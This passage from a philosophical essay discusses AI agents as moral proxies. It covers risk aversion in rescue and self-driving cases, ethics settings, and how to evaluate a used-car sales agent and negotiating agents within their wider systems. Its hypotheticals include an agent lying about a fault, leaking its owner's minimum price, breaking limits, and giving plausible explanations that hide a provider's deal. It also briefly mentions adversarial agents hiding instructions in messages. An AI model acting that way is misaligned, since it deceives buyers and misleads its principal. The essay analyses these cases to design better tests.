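| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 19% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

In the other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British road is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. A car carrying two people is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that it will kill the person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people.

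Over 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma calculates that changing lanes has about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250. She puts the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 at under 0.1 per cent. The correct figure is nearer 0.14 per cent, but the error does not weaken her argument. The chance that always changing lanes would kill more people in total than always staying is about one in ten thousand.

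Caution can seem reasonable to the driver and unreasonable to the regulator. The driver will probably face this choice once at most, and she wants to avoid the worst thing that could happen. The regulator can be almost sure that the cautious rule will lead to more deaths. If a single person held both views, that would be hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out about a similar pattern in 1963. Thoma replies that neither the driver nor the regulator need be inconsistent, because the driver never makes the regulator's choice.

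### Where the argument depends on its premises

The calculations assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one program. Suppose the rescue centres all use the same software to judge accident scenes, and the designer thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. A team sent to Accident 2 succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the software is sound and 10 per cent of the time if it is flawed, so the chance of success in any one case is still 50 per cent. But over 100 cases the risky rule now saves either about 270 people or about 30, and applying it to more cases does not make the result any safer. A designer who preferred to save 100 for certain would no longer seem unreasonably cautious. Risk neutrality is therefore harder to defend when the risks come from mistakes that every copy shares than when they come from the circumstances of each case.

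The number of cases matters too, along with how much better the gamble is on average. In the 34 per cent version of the rescue case, the risky rule has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people over 100 cases. That chance falls below 1 per cent only after about 27,000 cases. A national regulator might handle that many, but a single hospital won't. Thoma also accepts that a user who faces the same risky decision very often has a reason to be risk neutral about it herself. A dealer who sells a hundred cars a year, unlike a woman selling her only car, can make up for bad sales with good ones.

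Thoma also assumes that the designer must apply one rule to every case, which simplifies the arithmetic but isn't necessary for the argument. If half the cars stayed in lane and half changed, there would be 250 deaths on average, and switching more cars to the risky rule would reduce the number further. A designer who lets each driver choose has therefore still made a decision about the total, since she can estimate how many will choose caution.

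The premise most open to challenge is that one may be risk averse with other people's lives. Suppose the four accident victims don't know which accident they are in. Each has a 25 per cent chance of rescue if the team always goes to Accident 1 (a one-in-four chance of being there), and a 37.5 per cent chance if it always goes to Accident 2 (a three-in-four chance of being there, times a 50 per cent chance of rescue). All four would want the coordinator to gamble. Her caution protects her from having saved nobody, but it doesn't reflect what the victims would choose if they didn't know which accident they were in.

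Real victims are in a definite place, so a coordinator might think it unfair to abandon the person in Accident 1, whose rescue would be certain, for a gamble. Thoma deliberately sets aside reasons about how risks fall on different people, but this one may explain some of the appeal of Accident 1.

This explanation doesn't help with the lane-changing case. If the car stays in its lane, the person at the roadside bears a 0.3 per cent risk, whereas if it changes lanes, the two people in the other car each bear a 0.1 per cent risk. Changing lanes therefore causes fewer deaths on average and lowers the highest risk that any one person bears. The only reason to stay is that it avoids two deaths in one crash, and it is hard to see why that should be worse than two deaths in separate crashes. Thoma's argument that caution is permissible is much more convincing for the rescue centre than for the car.

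Liberal neutrality is also weaker here than it first appears. A liberal state mostly lets people decide for themselves how much risk to take with their own lives and savings. But it sets speed limits regardless of each driver's attitude to risk, because driving also puts other people at risk.

### Shared responsibility and the cost of each answer

Many writers hold that designers, users and others share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Thoma thinks her cases make this harder to maintain. If designers build cautious cars because drivers would want them, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths. If they build risk-neutral rescue systems because regulators would want them, it seems unfair to blame a local user when the team saves nobody but could have saved one person. Anyone who must answer for a decision has some claim to have it judged from her own position,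 and these claims conflict. Thoma adds that negotiation wouldn't solve this, because the parties would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one case or thousands.

This shows that designers and users can't always share responsibility for the same decision on the same grounds. They can still be responsible for different decisions. For example, the provider would be responsible for a rule against denying faults, and the owner for hiding the mechanic's report. Thoma grants part of this, noting that users usually make the final decision to deploy an agent. She also allows that designers might frame decisions from the user's position without giving the user any control, in which case most of the responsibility should stay with the designers.

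Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If agents are proxies for their users, designers must sometimes write rules that will almost certainly lead to more deaths, and regulators must allow those rules. If agents are proxies for designers or regulators, companies and governments gain control of decisions that individuals used to make, and some agents will act against even their users' considered judgement. A driver, for example, may have to live with the memory of a death caused by a choice she would never have made.

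Luck is a reason to judge the sum of many agents' choices rather than a single choice. Two people can buy the same self-driving car and use it in the same way, but only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of these cars should share the responsibility. Thoma observes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also remove the unfairness to the unlucky driver.

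Designers who build agents to maximise an average score have in effect already adopted the high-level answer, usually without discussing it. A language model that bargains for its user may not maximise any explicit score, so perhaps nobody chose its attitude to risk.

### Settings for each user

Some philosophers and lawyers would solve the problem by giving each user a *personal ethics setting*. Jason Millar argued in 2015 that the designers of self-driving cars should build in options and leave moral choices to the user. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe a control with which a passenger could choose an altruistic mode that favours other people, an impartial mode, or an egoistic mode that favours herself.

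A more refined knob lets the user give her own life a weight x and a third party's life the weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each person's weight by the probability that the person will be killed and chooses the action with the lower score. Suppose she sets x at 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and driving straight on has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the car drives on, although it would have swerved if the weights had been equal.

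Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for leaving the choice to the passenger. Necessity may excuse a driver who kills someone to save her own life, but it is less likely to excuse a programmer who made the choice in advance and was never in danger. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and a selfish setting should raise her insurance premium. The law would also have to limit selfishness. If she values her life at 99 times a pedestrian's, the car will choose the pedestrian's certain death over a 2 per cent risk of her own. A manufacturer whose knob allowed illegal settings would be liable too.

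The knob would make no difference to Thoma's car, however, because its passenger is safe in both lanes, and Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths when the passenger's life isn't at stake. Even when the knob matters, it changes only the weights, which the car multiplies by probabilities in a risk-neutral way. A user who wanted more caution would need a separate setting for risk, and Thoma says agents acting for their users should have one if they have ethics settings at all.

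Supporters of personal settings often call a compulsory setting paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, so the complaint assumes that the agent is the user's proxy. That assumption is plausible when the user wants to sacrifice herself to save a child, but much less plausible when she wants to sacrifice a pedestrian.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller raise a different objection, that people who choose their own settings can all end up less safe. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a presentation of their paper, gives the example they use. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. The cars meet in a situation where the occupants of one must die. If both cars are set to minimise deaths, one person dies, the one travelling alone. If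 both are set to protect their own occupants, an average of 1.5 people die.

To complete the comparison, suppose that chance determines which car controls the outcome. A passenger's risk of dying is then:

| | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Her car protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A passenger is safer in a car that protects her, whatever the other car does. But if everyone reasons this way, each person's risk rises from a third to a half. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Gogoll and Müller's conclusion that governments should require all cars to minimise harm to everyone affected.

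In the surveys reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people generally approved of cars that minimise deaths, but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. Respondents also tended to oppose a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

Someone who starts from the user's perspective can accept Gogoll and Müller's point. Thoma notes that users have good reason to agree to a common rule if it leaves each of them better off than separate choices would. A rule that everyone can endorse for their own reasons also respects liberal neutrality. In these cases, users and a regulator may want much the same design.

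But the example gives everyone a reason to agree only because it makes everyone equally likely to be alone. Somebody who always drives alone would die in all of these dilemmas under the common rule, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish, so she has no selfish reason to vote for the rule. Bracanović adds that a majority vote wouldn't make it right to sacrifice her, and cites a German ethics commission which held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others. He would forbid cars from having any rule for choosing between lives. That might avoid the dilemmas in which death is unavoidable, but Thoma's car still has to stay in its lane or leave it. Even a car built only to make fatal crashes as unlikely as possible would be following a rule about risk, and would change lanes.

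The reply that users could agree on a common rule also seems to fail in Thoma's own cases. A common rule helps in the prisoner's dilemma because each person's safety depends on what the other cars do. In the rescue and lane-changing cases, other agents' choices don't affect the odds, so a cautious user gains nothing herself by accepting a risk-neutral rule. Thoma concludes that such a user wouldn't endorse one.

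This overlooks that the user of a self-driving car also walks beside roads and rides in other people's cars. If all cars change lanes in such cases, 200 people die instead of 300, and she could be one of the 100 saved. She may prefer caution when she is the driver, but because she could also be a victim, she has a reason to want other people's cars to be risk neutral, and they have the same reason to want hers to be. That reason applies wherever users and victims are largely the same people. It wouldn't persuade someone who finds killing two people so terrible that she would rather run a greater risk of being killed herself.

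### One owner and ten thousand sales

Suppose a buyer in the used-car sale offers £4,000 today. If the agent waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will get £4,600 and a 40 per cent chance that it will get only £3,400. Waiting would bring in £4,120 on average, but the owner's rent is due and she would rather take the £4,000.

If a provider handling 10,000 independent sales like this made every agent wait, the owners would almost certainly receive about £1.2 million more in total. But about 4,000 of them would each get £600 less than they could have had, and the other owners' gains wouldn't help those 4,000 pay their rent. A rescue service should be concerned with the total number of lives saved because it owes help to everyone in its area. The provider's agents instead owe loyalty to each owner separately, and no owner has asked for the highest total. The high-level argument therefore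 gives the provider no reason to overrule a cautious owner about her own money.

The provider could use its position to help her instead. If it guaranteed every owner £4,050 and kept whatever the car sold for, it would make £70 a sale on average, and each owner would get more than £4,000 without any risk. But the provider would be risking its own money on the sale, which would create a conflict of interest, and a general fall in car prices could ruin it.

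Risks to buyers are different because buyers haven't agreed to share any owner's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance of falsely denying a fault. An owner might reasonably regard that as remote, but a provider that handles a million sales in which buyers ask about faults should expect about a thousand false answers, and it can't excuse them by saying that each lie was unlikely. For harms to third parties, the provider should judge its rules by their total effect, even though each agent works for one person, and an owner who wants a less careful agent isn't entitled to one.

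The provider still has to decide how cautious the agent should be with the owner's own interests. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes agents that are proxies for their users from agents that are more like off-the-shelf tools, and finds that the two call for different approaches to risk. An owner can expect a proxy to share her attitude to risk, so the agent would have to learn it or ask her. If the provider doesn't know her attitude, Thoma, borrowing a principle from the philosopher Lara Buchak, suggests following the most cautious view that a reasonable person might hold. Here that would mean accepting the £4,000, which protects an owner with rent to pay but costs a patient one £120 on average. Asking "Would you risk £600 for a better than even chance of gaining £600?" would serve both owners better. The owner may be unable to choose how an off-the-shelf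 tool handles risk, so the provider should tell her how it does before she lets it sell her car.

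## Whether a surrogate can be evaluated apart from its surroundings

A provider will probably test the car agent before releasing it to the public. A tester might put a mechanic's report in a made-up inbox, pose as a buyer, ask about the gearbox a thousand times and count the false answers. Suppose only one is false. Several philosophers and computer scientists would say that this figure doesn't establish how well the agent will behave, because no agent behaves well or badly on its own. They would rather evaluate the *socio-technical system*, the agent together with the people, organisations, rules and other machines around it.

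This reply could mean that evaluating the agent alone is *impossible*, because an agent without surroundings has no moral qualities to find, in which case the provider is wasting its money on the thousand questions. It could mean that such an evaluation is *incomplete*, because it reveals something real but not enough for a verdict. If so, the provider needs further tests. Or it could mean that the evaluation is *misleading*, because people who read the result will expect the wrong things of the agent, in which case the provider should be careful about what it advertises.

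### The argument from surroundings

The main argument against separate evaluation has four steps:

1. Whether an agent acts rightly depends partly on what its principal has authorised, what other people are entitled to, and what effects the act has.
2. These can differ between deployments even if the agent does exactly the same thing.
3. A test of the agent alone leaves them out or fixes them at values that the tester chose.
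4. Therefore, a test of the agent alone can't settle whether the agent acts rightly when people use it.

The same answer from an agent can be acceptable in one sale and not in another. Suppose the agent answers every question about faults with "I can't comment on the car's condition, but you're welcome to have it inspected." If a woman is selling her own car, this is honest and within her rights. If she owns the car jointly with a brother who wants buyers to know about the gearbox, the agent may lack the authority to keep quiet. If a dealer is selling the car, English law requires the dealer to volunteer important information that a private seller may keep to herself. And if the fault is in the brakes and the buyer plans to drive home that night, silence could kill somebody.

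Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will say that the first step has exceptions. If the agent reads the mechanic's report and then denies the fault, she can condemn the denial without asking who authorised it. She is right about this case, and it shows that tests are better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A provider that sees the agent lie in a test inbox has good reason not to release it, but if the agent tells the truth there, the provider still has to find out what other situations it will face.

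The third step is true, but fixing the conditions doesn't make a test worthless. Engineers crash cars into a barrier at a set speed. The results apply only to those conditions, but they become useful when combined with knowledge of how people really crash. The argument therefore shows that separate evaluation is incomplete. Showing that it is impossible would require the further premise that the agent has no moral features of its own to test.

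### Designer, program and user

Johnson comes close to supplying that premise. She distinguishes an *artefact*, such as a program or a machine, from a *technology*, which also includes the practices, relationships and knowledge around it. She thinks that picking out an artefact as a separate thing already abstracts it from the activities that give it a function. When a computer does something, she describes three sets of intentions acting as one: the designer's, the user's, and the directedness that the designer built into the computer. In the car sale, the provider tuned the agent to close deals, the owner gave it a price and her inbox, and the program wrote the email.

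Even if the action belongs to all three members of the triad, Johnson says that any of them, including the program, can be the focus of moral analysis. She says that separating computers from their social context can be misleading, but she doesn't say it always is. A tester can therefore examine how the designers have set the program up to respond.

Johnson and Miller argue that, where agency and responsibility are at issue, people should conceive of computer systems in ways that keep them *tethered* to the humans who create and deploy them, because a description without those people can hide who is responsible. "The agent lied once in a thousand conversations," for example, leaves out the provider that wrote the agent's instructions and decided that one lie in a thousand was acceptable. The recommendation is about how to describe computers, so a tester could still count lies and follow it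 by publishing those instructions along with the figure.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, agrees with Johnson that artefacts aren't moral agents, but wants to account for their influence. He proposes a *structural ethics*, which studies networks of people and things. A *moral factor* is anything in a network that helps determine a moral outcome or influences how somebody behaves. Factors can be positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in safe driving, while a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental one.

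Brey's example of a network is a camera system in a public place. To find out whether it protects privacy, one has to examine the cameras, the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and the room where the images are shown or stored. Software that blurs faces won't protect anybody if the operators can turn the blurring off. The network around the car agent includes the website's rules, the buyer's knowledge of cars and the price of an inspection.

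A test of the agent alone can easily miss accidental factors. An early version of the car agent might answer questions at such tedious length that it usually mentions the gearbox, which helps buyers although nobody intended it. If the provider then trained the agent to be brief, buyers would learn less, even though the new version would be no more willing to lie.

Structural ethics still allows components to be tested. Brey says one can study a piece of camera software within a particular network, or separately from any one network by considering how it would protect privacy across many possible ones. A tester could do the same with the car agent by testing it with a private seller, a dealer, joint owners, and websites with strict and lax rules. Good behavior in all of these cases would be much better evidence than a thousand repetitions of one conversation, though it would not cover networks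 that nobody thought of.

### Making the system the unit of ethics

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) go further in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. They argue that ethics inherently involves multiple agents, since it includes one party's concern for another and an idea of justice. Because an agent can follow an unethical instruction correctly or an ethical one incorrectly, they want the system itself to have social and technical controls. Their systems contain principals, who are people or organisations that make decisions, and agents that help them. The owner and the buyer would both be principals, each perhaps with an agent. Other people, such as a patient being transferred by doctors and nurses, have a stake in the system but make no decisions in it.

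They distinguish two kinds of *ethical posture*. An agent's posture is its way of responding to the values of the people it affects. A system's posture is its way of treating everybody's values together, for instance by equalising people's satisfaction as far as possible or by maximising the total. Suppose the car agent raises sellers' income by £1 million but leaves a few buyers with large repair bills. The same agent might be acceptable on a website that aims at the highest total welfare but not on one that aims at equality.

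Murukannaiah and colleagues expect designers to assess the correctness of a system separately, and the correctness of its agents conditional on that system. They give the example of an agent that decides how loudly a phone rings. If it always puts safety before privacy, it may let a relative's call ring aloud during a meeting. How many norms this breaks depends on what the people nearby expect. On this view, an evaluation of an agent is incomplete until it names the system to which it applies.

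Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, explain that engineers might find this attractive because a system's norms give agents a practical basis for decisions without requiring them to solve hard moral problems from first principles. If the used-car website requires sellers to declare known faults, the agent can follow that rule even if its owner never thought about the question. A tester can check whether the agent follows the rule by changing it and seeing whether the advertisement changes. But an agent that follows any rule it finds will behave well only on websites with good rules.

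Norms also change, as do the people who live by them. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat each principal and her agent as a single *actor*. A system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its actors' values align with its norms. On a website where most sellers want to be honest and the rules require them to declare faults, those sellers can follow both their values and the rules. If thousands of new sellers arrive who care only about a quick sale, the system is no longer in equilibrium, and an agent's earlier test results can be out of date even though its software hasn't changed.

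Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures of misalignment for single actors, groups and whole systems, and over time. They also want ways to predict tipping points, such as when so many people ignore a rule that it collapses. They argue that counting violations isn't enough, because people may obey a rule out of fear without accepting it. Their paper sets out a research programme, and the measures don't exist yet.

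Even with good measures, agents could reach equilibrium without acting rightly. Sellers and buyers might be content with a rule that lets everyone keep quiet about worn brakes, because it makes cars cheap. A pedestrian hit by one of those cars never joined the website, so her values don't count towards its equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that disobedience can be desirable, and they say that a principal becomes more accountable as her agent becomes more autonomous. This protects third parties, but it makes the principal most accountable when she has the least control, and it leaves out the provider.

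### Judging an agent by what it does

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, defends a different approach. Nobody can read a language model's reasons off its billions of parameters, so he proposes judging it by its observable behaviour. He assumes that such a model has no moral understanding, and accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He sets out ten criteria:

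| Criterion | What it requires | How Brophy would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Acting in line with widely accepted moral principles | Experts review responses to dilemmas |
| Context sensitivity | Adjusting to the details of a situation | The same reviews, across varied cases |
| Normative integrity | Keeping to stated values and resisting bias | Audits of training data and stress tests |
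| Metaethical awareness | Recognising reasonable disagreement | Ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | Withstanding attacks and unexpected inputs | Deliberate attempts to break it |
| Trustworthiness | Giving people good grounds to rely on it | Other criteria, user surveys and observed reliance |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction | Speed and success of corrections |
| Partial transparency | Giving useful insight into its decisions | Clarity and usefulness of its explanations |
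| Functional autonomy | Working without constant supervision | Tasks completed within ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Finding good answers to new problems | Judgement of its solutions to unfamiliar cases |

A tester can check an agent against most of Brophy's criteria without releasing it, and the criteria cover much more than whether it lies. But the verdict still depends on the agent's surroundings, because Brophy defines moral concordance relative to specific contexts, and his measure of trustworthiness includes how people rely on the system once it is in use. He also admits that current tools can't rigorously guarantee moral competence. His criteria are best understood as a list of what to test in each kind of deployment.

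The partial transparency criterion has a weakness that matters for surrogates. Brophy counts an explanation as useful if it gives a coherent and ethically sound justification, even if it doesn't describe what caused the decision. He calls this *sound confabulation*, and points out that people also tend to justify their moral judgements after making them. But Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, which overpays because of its provider's deal, could explain that the more expensive seller delivers faster. That explanation may be true and sensible, but it hides the deal, which is what the shopper most needs to know about. A tester who doesn't know about the deal either would give the agent a good mark.

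### Testing three duties

Some of a surrogate's duties may be narrow enough to test once and for all. Honesty to the principal, confidentiality and respect for authority seem the best candidates, because each concerns the agent's relation to one person.

Honesty to the principal comes closest to being testable apart from the agent's surroundings. A tester can let the agent sell a car, ask it to report to the owner, and compare the report with the record of what it did. This lets the tester identify a false report without knowing much about the world. Omissions are harder to judge, because the agent can't tell the owner about every message, and what the owner would want to know depends on the owner. A joint owner might want to hear that her brother has been writing to buyers, while another owner might find such news a waste of time.

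To test confidentiality, the tester gives the agent a secret, such as the owner's minimum price of £4,000 for a car, and tries to get it out. Even if the agent never states the figure, its conduct might reveal it. If every copy of the agent advertises cars at 15 per cent above the owner's minimum, a buyer who has used the agent himself can work out the minimum from a price of £4,600. The agent can therefore reveal its secret to people who know how it works, even if nobody who meets it only once could discover it.

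Who may know a secret also depends on the deployment. Telling the owner's brother about the gearbox is a breach of confidence if he might buy the car, but a duty if he owns half of it.

In a test of respect for authority, the agent has a limit and a reason to break it, such as a buyer who offers £3,900, which is below the owner's minimum, and says he is leaving in five minutes. If the agent accepts, it fails. If it declines or asks the owner, the tester learns that it keeps to limits it knows about, but not what it would do if the owner had changed the limit by phone or her brother had sent a different one, as may happen in real use.

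The verdicts from all three tests are conditional, but some conditions are easier to satisfy than others. The verdict that an agent reports its sales truthfully should hold almost anywhere, while the verdict that it reveals secrets only to people entitled to them depends on somebody having told the agent who those people are.

The formula for behavioural matching helps to show which test results carry over to new surroundings. The agent determines how likely each action is in a given situation, while the surroundings determine how often that situation arises. Suppose the agent falsely denies the fault to 0.1 per cent of patient buyers, but to 5 per cent of those who threaten to walk away. On a website where 2 per cent of buyers make such threats, it lies in about 0.2 per cent of conversations. On one where 40 per cent do, it lies in about 2.1 per cent. A provider that published only the first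 website's average would mislead sellers on the second, but publishing the separate rates for the two kinds of buyer would let sellers calculate the average for their own website.

This repair works only if the rates stay the same. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) argue that technical design and social context together determine how AI agents behave and what impact they have. Other people's messages become part of the agent's input, so a buyer who has learned which arguments work on it may elicit lies that no tester saw.

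### When both sides have the agent

Even an agent that performs every duty perfectly can have effects that a separate test doesn't reveal. Suppose a negotiating agent reliably wins its user £100 against a person bargaining without help, and costs £10 per sale. Without agents, the seller and buyer of a car would settle on £4,300. If only the seller has the agent, the price rises to £4,400. If only the buyer has it, the price falls to £4,200. If both have it, their advantages cancel out and they settle on £4,300 again. Compared with a sale without agents, the results are:

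| | Buyer has no agent | Buyer has the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has no agent | Seller £0, buyer £0 | Seller −£100, buyer +£90 |
| Seller has the agent | Seller +£90, buyer −£100 | Seller −£10, buyer −£10 |

Each person is £90 better off with the agent than without it, whatever the other person does. So both pay for it, and each ends up £10 worse off than if neither had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between passengers who choose selfish cars.

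If a share q of both buyers and sellers use the agent, and they meet at random, a user's average result is 90 − 100q pounds. She does better than in a world without agents as long as fewer than 90 per cent of people have one. Somebody without the agent loses 100q pounds on average. The average loss across everybody is 10q pounds, because the £100 moves from one person to another and the fees go to the provider.

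The provider's test was accurate, since the agent does win £100 against an unaided opponent. But a customer who expects to be £90 richer will be disappointed once most buyers have the agent too, so advertising that figure is misleading. The agent may still be honest, keep every secret and obey every limit, so the customer's disappointment doesn't show that it is doing something wrong. The loss comes from the arrangement, which the website's operators are best placed to change, for instance by requiring fixed prices.

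The example also assumes that the agent only shifts money. If it saves each user an evening of haggling that she values at £15, both sides end up £5 better off. Agents might also find buyers whom the owner would never have met, though whether they do again depends on the market.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) state in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components doesn't always produce good behaviour in the whole, so one has to assess effects on the whole system in light of its goal. They develop scenarios rather than run experiments. In one, agents that trade electricity all follow similar strategies and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. The scenarios give reason to look for such effects but don't establish how often they occur.

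### Experiments with interacting agents

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when agents deal with each other. Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Because the customers were invented, the researchers knew what each one wanted and could calculate how well each agent had served its customer.

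The best models came close to the optimal result only when the search gave them ideal options, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

A tester could have discovered this preference with a single agent by changing the order of the offers, but she would not have seen its effect on a market. If the first reply usually wins, businesses have a reason to spend money on speed and little reason to improve what they sell. Customers then get worse offers, even from businesses that would have preferred to compete on quality.

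In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Different models obtained significantly different results for the people they represented. Some buyers' agents overspent, and some agents accepted unreasonable deals. The price an agent gets depends on the opposing agent, just as a chess player's results depend on the opponent, so a claim that an agent gets good prices is incomplete unless it specifies the opponent.

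Anthropic tried something similar with real people and real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Its model Claude represented 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, in a market for their own belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market for comparison, and in some of them it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they were worse off.

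The participants were colleagues at an AI company trading small items, so strangers selling cars may behave differently. The result about noticing still matters for Brophy's criteria, because his measure of trustworthiness relies partly on user surveys, and a survey would have missed the disadvantage here. The company could detect it only because it had run several versions of the same market, which an ordinary user can't do.

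### The used car again

A tester can answer many questions about the car agent with only a made-up inbox and a scripted buyer. She can see whether the agent reads the mechanic's report before it answers, whether it ever denies the fault, and whether it refuses £3,900 when its limit is £4,000. She can compare its account of the sale with its emails, tell it to stop halfway through, and change the website's rules to see whether it adapts. She should do all this with the provider's real instructions in place, because they may make an otherwise honest agent dishonest.

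Other questions, such as whether a reply is misleading, can't be answered without real buyers. An experienced buyer may take "I can't comment on the car's condition" as a warning, while a first-time buyer may find it reassuring. Researchers would have to show people the reply and ask what they believe about the gearbox. If many think it is fine, the agent is deceiving them even though its reply is true.

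If the buyer has an agent too, the tester should pair the car agent with a copy of itself, with weaker and stronger models, and with one built to exploit it. The last might work out the owner's minimum from the advertised price, or hide instructions in a message. The tester should record what both sides gain and lose, because the tester could not tell from the seller's price alone that an agent had won by confusing a weaker opponent.

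Some facts emerge only after thousands of people have started using the agent, such as how many owners forget what is in their inboxes, how many buyers threaten to walk away, and whether honest sellers leave the website because agents make every car sound equally good. The provider can watch for these things, but it won't see everything, because it has only the agent's emails. The website has the complaints, and perhaps only the buyer's garage knows that the gearbox failed. Somebody would have to combine these records to count the agent's lies in real sales.
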